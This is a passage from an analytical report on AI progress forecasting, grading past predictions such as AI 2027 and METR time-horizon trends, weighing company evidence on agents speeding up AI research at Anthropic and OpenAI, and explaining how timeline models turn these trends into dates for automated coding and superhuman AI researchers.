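The older trend's error is different, because all eight later models landed above the line. If each model were equally likely to land above or below it, independently of the others, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. But companies build each model on what they learned from the last, so the misses are not independent, and the result is closer to one large miss than to eight small ones. It is still what one would expect if the trend had become steeper when reasoning models and agents arrived.

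As with METR's own two rates, a trend that gave more weight to newer models did much better. The line Malo and colleagues fitted to models released from 2023 to April 2026 reaches a working week around December 2026, a year earlier than their line for all the data since 2019.

Cotra did about as well on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra's median forecast for the best score at the end of 2026 was 169, which is about three months of progress below the present record.

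### The grade for *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made predictions about many measures, so Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by how fast progress came relative to the scenario. If a change takes six months in the scenario and nine in reality, the pace is 67%. Averaged across categories of prediction, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they added that a preliminary analysis with more data gave about 75%.

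The parts of that average vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated the predicted speed-up of AI research as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025.

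The grade for the time horizon forecast depends on which prediction is used. The graph that accompanied the scenario contained an error. The 80% horizon rose at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central version of the underlying model. The 66% figure is the fairer grade for a public forecast, because readers saw the graph, but the 104% figure is a better guide to whether the model is worth using again.

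The method of averaging matters nearly as much. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over single predictions instead of categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure, which is to their credit because they were judging their own work. Any figure between 65% and 84% supports the same broad conclusion that AI progressed quickly in 2025 but more slowly than in the scenario. At 65%, AI made about six months of the scenario's progress in the nine months from April to the end of the year.

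Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his expected date for automated coding more than a year earlier, even though progress had been graded as slower than predicted. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to METR's results for newer models.

### Whether levels were easier to forecast than methods

Over a year or so, capability levels were in one practical sense easier to forecast than changes in method, since anyone could extend a recent trend and come within two doublings. No comparable rule exists for methods. Kokotajlo had to reason about what the technology made possible, and OpenAI knew its own plans.

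Levels also change more smoothly than one would expect from the list of famous methods. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in algorithms to many small changes, and only a little to breakthroughs like the transformer. A forecaster can extrapolate the total improvement without knowing which small change comes next.

The advantage shrinks over longer periods. Kokotajlo's story covered five years, while the time-horizon forecasts in the table covered at most 16 months. Over five years, a doubling time of 196 days gives 9.3 doublings and one of 131 days gives 13.9, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 25. Both rates come from METR's data. To choose the right rate five years out, a forecaster has to know whether something like reasoning training will arrive. The older trend failed in 2025 for this reason, so a long-range forecast of levels also depends on an implicit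 forecast of methods.

The forecasts of methods that were counted as successes were also judged less rigorously. METR measured the time horizons that Greenblatt and Cotra had predicted, but OpenAI judged its own research intern, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own description of agents, and a single reader judged the 2021 story. A harsher grader could mark these forecasts down without getting any fact wrong, because words like "agent" and "intern" are so vague. On a fair comparison, forecasters were probably worse at predicting when methods would arrive than the published grades suggest, and about as good at predicting their order.

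### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues are more pessimistic about forecasting methods, and consider it nearly impossible to predict "true" paradigm shifts or their effects. Kokotajlo's story doesn't refute this, because they use the term narrowly. They define the current paradigm as the pretraining of large transformers, followed by further training, including reinforcement learning. They count long reasoning and tool use as parts of this paradigm, and training models to act in interactive environments as an evolution of it. A true shift would be something like a completely new network design, or hardware that imitates how neurons fire.

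On that definition, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI all predicted evolutions, and the field has had no true shift since large-scale pretraining established the current paradigm in 2020. That period is too short to show that such shifts are rare. If they came at random once every 2.2 years on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in the six and a half years since GPT-3, and a 37% chance of seeing at least one in the next year.

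It is also easier in hindsight to tell a shift in method from an evolution of an existing one. The transformer grew out of attention, a technique that lets a network refer back to selected words, which machine translation researchers had used since 2014. A specialist in 2017 could have called the transformer an evolution. Hardly anyone foresaw that a design for translation would end up in nearly every language model.

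Genewein and colleagues offer a usable test, calling a change an evolution if a large research community is already working on it with leading models. Such methods appear in research before they become important. Researchers had published work on chain of thought 32 months before o1, and on agents 31 months before the general release of Claude Code. A forecaster who follows the research can therefore list candidates a year or two in advance. Choosing among them is hard, because most published techniques never become a main source of gains, and the delay from first publication to wide use has ranged from 4 to 31 months.

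True paradigm shifts may come with a weaker warning. Genewein and colleagues expect them mostly after progress under the current paradigm plateaus, when researchers have more reason to try something else. The main measures of ability showed no such plateau by the end of 2026, which makes a forced change of paradigm somewhat less likely in the near future. However, the transformer was introduced while older designs were still improving.

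Current candidates for evolutions include much longer working memory and continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work after release. In a story written in 2021, Kokotajlo imagined researchers in 2025 trying to make AI systems learn better as they worked. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still describe continual learning as one of the missing ingredients of human-level AI and give no date for it.

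## What AI companies' own records show about agents speeding up AI research

Agents could speed up AI progress by doing some of the research that produces their successors. Reasoning training made models better, but people still did nearly all the research behind the next model. Agents can write the code, run the experiments and monitor the training runs. If that makes research faster, better agents will arrive sooner and speed it up again. A trend fitted to years when agents contributed little would then understate future progress.

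Forecasts depend heavily on how much agents speed up AI research. A target four years away at the old pace is two years away if the overall pace of progress doubles, but about three and a half years away if it rises by 15%. Public benchmarks show how fast models improve but not why. The best evidence for that comes from inside the companies, which choose how much of it to publish.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

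METR had unusually close access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR sent the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

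METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI).

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
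|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The earlier period begins around the time of the 2024 speed-up, so METR compares the past year with a pace that was already fast. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the rise of the recent line on METR's graph at about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to the rate Epoch AI found on its public index after April 2024.

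Unreleased models strengthen the case for a change of slope. A single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this explanation fails once internal models are included, and that they raise the estimated change in slope from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.9. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. The jump may be hard to repeat. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the jump may reflect a larger class of model or tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

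The lower figure for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error. METR also suggests that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor comparison. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, as Naam argued about Mythos Preview in the spring.

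### The evidence METR could not publish

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

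Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence" METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. The redacted evidence may not settle the question, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

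An episode from August shows how much the wording of a public summary can hide. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

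The difference between "nearly 2" and "2" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at an AI-driven doubling of the pace. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

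### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also published a longer record of its engineers' output in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which counts the lines of code each engineer merged into the company's shared codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when agents began to work alone for longer. On Anthropic's chart, the number was about 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

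Agents clearly caused most of this rise. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the merged code before the Claude Code preview in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. The effect on research is much less clear, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work would not have been done without AI. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so they did not save Anthropic four years of research.

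Anthropic also has some evidence about research judgement. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 cases, each percentage could be off by 8 or 9 points. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher chose badly, a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The increase between the two models is more informative, though it depends on Claude being a fair judge.

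### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's September report announcing its automated research intern measures agent use in money and time. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at public prices, and the top tenth by usage were using over $7,000. The research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked.

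These figures measure OpenAI's research inputs rather than its results, so an agent that runs all day on a task and fails still adds a day to the total. In August, researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. Only a tiny share of the agents' output went to high-level planning.

The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives a better measure. OpenAI found that agents succeeded without help on 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

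If success falls with task length as gradually as it did for GPT-5, the rise from 23% to 46% equals about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon. At METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would take between six and seven months, so OpenAI's agents seem to have improved at real research tasks about as fast as at METR's tests. But a 46% success rate puts their 50% horizon on research tasks at roughly three hours, much shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

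OpenAI's November report also lists the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as an output of research, along with lines of code and experiments. Only the index measures whether the models got better, since more code and more experiments could simply mean more activity.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Faster coding speeds up the development of a model by much less than it speeds up coding, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding, and that agents make coding eight times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A job that took 10 hours would then take 5 hours of other work and 5/8 of an hour of coding, or about 5.6 hours in total, so researchers would work about 1.8 times as fast.

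Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so algorithms improve at a rate proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If labour becomes 1.8 times as productive and experiment compute stays on its old trend, algorithms improve about 1.3 times as fast (√1.8).

AI progress comes both from better algorithms and from training models with more compute. If each source supplied half the growth in effective compute, and the eightfold gain in coding makes algorithmic progress 1.3 times as fast while compute grows at the same rate as before, overall progress becomes (1.3 + 1)/2, or about 1.2 times as fast.

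| What AI speeds up | Speed of research labour | Speed of progress in algorithms | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only, 8 times | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All research work, 4 times | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All research work, 9 times | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| All research work, 12 times | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The first row may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. When code takes less time to write, a team can use more of it, for example by testing an idea that it would otherwise have argued about. Under a common economic formula that allows for this, labour becomes √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, which raises the overall pace by about a third, still far short of a doubling. If Anthropic's progress has doubled because of AI, agents must be speeding up much besides coding.

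OpenAI's records support the idea that experiment compute is scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed computing power to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting to run. Faster coding helps such researchers less than it would if chips were idle.

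The gap between activity and results also appears outside AI companies. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) notes that economists have not posted a flood of new papers, despite excitement about using AI for research.

### How much faster researchers think they work

Companies can also ask their staff about uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees in its research teams, who gave a median estimate of producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, the uplift reported in informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, where staff replied with emoji, had reached 12 times. METR treated the chat polls as very loose evidence.

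Survey answers about how much AI speeds up people's work can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 developers 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers afterwards believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. Today's agents are far better than the tools in that trial, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed now.

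Another bias comes from the choice of tasks. METR's (2026) survey of technical workers separates gains in speed from gains in value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project. Anthropic tried to avoid this bias by asking about work that people would have done anyway.

The wording of a survey question may also affect the answers. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long staff had spent answering it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that people who happily report being 12 times as productive might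 not agree that they were 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing.

OpenAI asked researchers how much they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3.

The conversion from headcount to speed assumes that making each researcher faster by some factor helps more than enlarging the team by the same factor. Ten people can't do one person's week of work in half a day, because they have to divide it up and wait for one another. In Tadepalli's figures, a team that works 7 times as fast is worth a team about 50 times as large, or roughly 7 squared. By the same rule, a team that loses 40% of its staff works √0.6, or about 0.77, times as fast. If the latest models make up for that loss,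 their uplift must be 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

This figure measures the gain over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI, so the total uplift at OpenAI must be larger. But the comparison with GPT-5.2 is more relevant to progress since October 2025 because it covers nearly the same period. The figure is also a guess about a sacrifice that no researcher actually had to make.

### Cotra and Tadepalli on the same report

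Cotra uses METR's doubling to estimate the uplift in labour. If better software alone has doubled the speed of overall progress, algorithms must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, then squares it to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers who work faster use up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about the same rate as before, so the uplift has to keep rising to sustain the new pace of progress. Cotra thinks that after several months at that pace, the necessary uplift may be about 10, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12 that staff report.

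The agreement is weaker support than it looks because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, and the only independent check on the resulting uplift estimate is a set of emoji polls.

Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but changed position a few weeks later. One objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute, so Tadepalli thinks that Anthropic probably did, and that the extra compute mattered about as much as the uplift.

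Cotra's simple model, without the allowance for ideas becoming harder to find, shows what difference this would make. The table lists the uplift needed for each overall acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Uplift needed if experiment compute stayed on trend | Uplift needed if it reached twice its trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 25 | 12.5 |

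Doubling experiment compute halves the uplift required. The doubling alone cannot explain METR's main estimate, because it would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2. Tadepalli gets a similar figure, 1.24, from a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt. With an uplift of only 1.3, experiment compute would have to be six times its trend to produce an acceleration of 1.9. But if the true acceleration is 1.3 or 1.4, an uplift close to the one implied by OpenAI's survey would be enough.

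The objection also leaves out agents' indirect effects. If Anthropic moved compute into experiments because agents had made its researchers faster, agents are partly responsible for the gain from that compute too. But the company can't keep shifting compute this way indefinitely, because experiments can't use more than 100% of it.

Tadepalli also finds the uplift Cotra needs implausible. If AI made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree, and OpenAI's researchers gave very different answers. An uplift of 1.3 would raise overall progress by only 10 to 12%, and Tadepalli expects the true figure at Anthropic to be only a little higher.

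This is the strongest of Tadepalli's points because it relies on a choice between things of known value rather than a vague question about speed. But the answers come from OpenAI, and Anthropic may use agents more effectively and may have better unreleased models. Someone could easily settle the matter by asking Anthropic's researchers the same question.

Finally, Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although the company had seemed far behind six months earlier. If better internal models let a company improve faster, the leaders should have pulled away from everyone else. DeepMind's own figures on research automation also look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. This is weaker evidence, because DeepMind has enormous computing power and can learn from what competitors publish, and Tadepalli accepts that it may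 still be behind on unreleased models. Still, its recovery makes it unlikely that uplift from agents already determines which company leads.

### October 2025 compared with 2024

The 2024 speed-up appears in several public measures and across several companies. Researchers can also compare a model with extended thinking on and off, which gives some direct evidence of what reasoning adds. The case for a second speed-up in October 2025 rests mainly on one company's internal index and on evidence about what caused the speed-up that the public can't see.

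Public measures show at most a modest change. In November 2026, the best score on Epoch AI's index was 3 to 5 points above the line for reasoning models. It would have been about 14 points above if it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and 6 points above if it had risen 1.4 times as fast. The line includes some models from 2026, which raises it and hides part of any acceleration, but not enough to hide a gap of 14 points.

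METR's time horizons do not show the pace of progress doubling either. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months. Had that pace then doubled, Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025 would have grown to about 480 hours a year later. METR's new suite instead puts recent models at around 40 hours. The tasks changed and each estimate is uncertain, but the difference is more than tenfold. The public results exclude the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate for Anthropic, so they might not yet reflect a recent acceleration there.

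The timing is also evidence against agents having caused a sudden break. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's engineers were merging 2.5 times as much code as before. Even under the formula that gives the higher estimate, that would have raised the overall pace by about 13%. The models released that autumn were also based on research done months earlier, when agents were weaker. This is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025. By the middle of 2026, code output had risen to eight times its old level, and agents at OpenAI were running for longer than people worked. A substantial contribution from AI is therefore much more plausible in 2026 than in 2025.

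Anthropic's progress probably sped up around October 2025, and agents probably explain a growing part of the faster pace since then. But the public evidence fits a gradual rise in their contribution better than a sudden one, so October 2025 does not yet mark a break due to agents in the way that 2024 marks one due to reasoning. Most of the public figures are compatible with a modest overall effect, with progress at 1.1 to 1.5 times its earlier pace. If Cotra is right that agents are the main cause and that their effect compounds, Anthropic's index should soon rise faster than 29 points a year, and the public measures should start to accelerate too.

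## How forecasters turn these trends into dates

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to choose a starting point, a rate and a target. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, or 33 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach that length. If it doubles every 7 months, that takes 35 months and ends in October 2028. If it doubles every 4.3 months, that takes 22 months and ends in September 2027. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that takes 18 months and ends in May 2027.

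The forecast date depends as much on the target as on the rate of growth. The table below shows how long it would take to get from the same 5-hour horizon to each of four targets. It assumes that the 80% horizon is 2.45 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 4.3 months | At 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | 5.1 | 35 months | 22 months | 18 months |
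| One year of work, 50% success | 8.6 | 61 months | 37 months | 31 months |
| One year of work, 80% success | 11.1 | 78 months | 48 months | 40 months |
| Three years of work, 80% success | 12.7 | 89 months | 55 months | 46 months |

The month-long target arrives 17 months earlier at the fastest rate than at the slowest. Changing the target to three years of work at 80% success delays the date by 28 months, even at the fastest rate. Daniel Kokotajlo has used both of the 80% targets in the table as his estimate of what full coding automation requires, and nobody has a good way to choose between them. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also be changing. A reader commented on *METR Time Horizons* that the two used to rise in lockstep but have recently diverged.

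### How the AI Futures Model works

The best-documented attempt to turn these trends into dates is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It is a single simulation that runs from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecaster first sets the amount of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed for an Automated Coder (AC). An AC is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In the original version, the forecaster guessed the time horizon an AC would need and how quickly the horizon rises with effective compute.

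Before that point, AI does a growing share of the coding. The simulation combines coding labour with compute for experiments to calculate how fast research goes. In the model's research feedback loop, research makes algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding.

In the model, once AI does all the coding, further acceleration depends on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each estimate that the best human researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. An AI that can do all the coding and matches the best researchers' taste counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The next stage is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI),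 which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The dates depend heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Thomas Kwa calculated that changing this one setting could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The best 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026, so reaching one year of work takes 10.4 doublings. In a simplified model where every doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches one year in October 2029. If the first doubling still takes four months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves to July 2028. If each takes 10% more, it moves to December 2031. The few years of noisy measurements available are compatible with all three scenarios.

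### Coding uplift as another yardstick

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two alternative measures, AI companies' revenue and engineers' uplift in coding. They gave uplift the most weight because they find it easier to estimate how much uplift an AC would provide.

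Their simplest version has three inputs. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes when one input changes.

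| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of the AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | April 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

These dates span less than three years, compared with the 21 years that the time-horizon setting can produce. But the inputs are partly opinions. The faster doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend.

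*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading company's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three authors extrapolate that relationship to estimate the revenue of a company with an AC. They assume revenue will grow more slowly than in recent years because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

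Kokotajlo was struck that the time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is some evidence that no single measure is badly misleading, but it would be stronger if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views.

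### Four sets of dates in a year

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than in the scenario. He and Lifland have since published four sets of forecasts.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | Less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
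| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | Faster growth of the time horizon and, for Kokotajlo, a lower target |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | Evidence from uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December 2025 model gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. Much of that delay came from the group's revised view of research feedback, as they now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding. This revision was due more to the change in their assumptions than to changes in reasoning models and agents, which had not become worse.

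In April, AI Futures Project revised its dates, citing the newer METR task suite and strong results from Claude Opus 4.6 and other models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one.

With a constant doubling time, the old assumptions put the AC 66 months after April 2026, and the new ones about 42 months after. The faster measured doubling accounts for 16 to 18 months of the difference, or roughly two thirds to three quarters, and the lower target for 6 to 9 months, depending on which is counted first. The lower target reflects a new judgement about what the measured pace meant. The measured pace combines the effects of reasoning training and better agents, which cannot be separated here.

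The August changes were smaller. Kokotajlo also considered how closely events were following *AI 2027*. The AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. This comparison moved his forecast by only a month.

Lifland had more reason to distrust the model. Its predecessor had given December 2028 for a milestone slightly harder than the AC. Lifland had predicted 2030, and by August 2026 thought that date looked closer to right. Lifland also expected shortages of training data to cause some delay, and gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after October 2070. Halstead, whose median was January 2029, also lowered the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

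The earlier forecasts never made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. The August update assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its dates are earlier than they would be for someone who expects a pause.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group forecast much earlier dates. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. Lifland's change is larger than the table suggests, because an SAR must do everything an AC does and also have superb research taste.

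The main cause of the update was METR's study of Anthropic. From it, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, their reconstruction of *AI 2027* reaches that figure around April 2027, so by this estimate reality is about five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

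They estimated the date of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift from each point of the capabilities index keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks automated | Late 2027 |
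| Staff's reported uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Because most of these methods leave out future research feedback, they help show how much of Kokotajlo's revision depends on it. His August median for an SAR was around the end of 2028. Extending the recent pace of improvement in research taste, with no further acceleration, moves that date 15 to 17 months earlier. The filtered simulation, which includes future feedback, moves it another five to seven months earlier. Part of that additional shift isn't due to feedback, because the runs that survive the filter usually start with better research taste.

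At least two thirds of the shift comes from the pace Anthropic had apparently already reached. If that pace came partly from experiment compute or from catching up with rivals, it is less safe to assume it will continue through 2027.

The filtered simulation assumes the 1.7-fold speed-up is real. But when a careful model gives a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR's method would produce an estimate this high 60% of the time if the speed-up were really that large, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. The estimate should then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only 20%. Someone who distrusted the model and started at 20% would end at 60%.

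Lifland and colleagues tested one weaker version. When they also required the simulated speed-up to be only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates became later, because these runs were accelerating more slowly than most runs that passed the first filter. They have not established why the outcome was so unlikely under their model, and they call their analysis of the question highly preliminary.

### METR's simpler model

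A model with fewer assumptions gives later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa wrote it in February 2026, before most of the year's evidence. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

In the first equation, S is the efficiency of algorithms, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks doubles the labour available for each of the rest. The constants α and ζ set how much labour and compute help, and β sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads.

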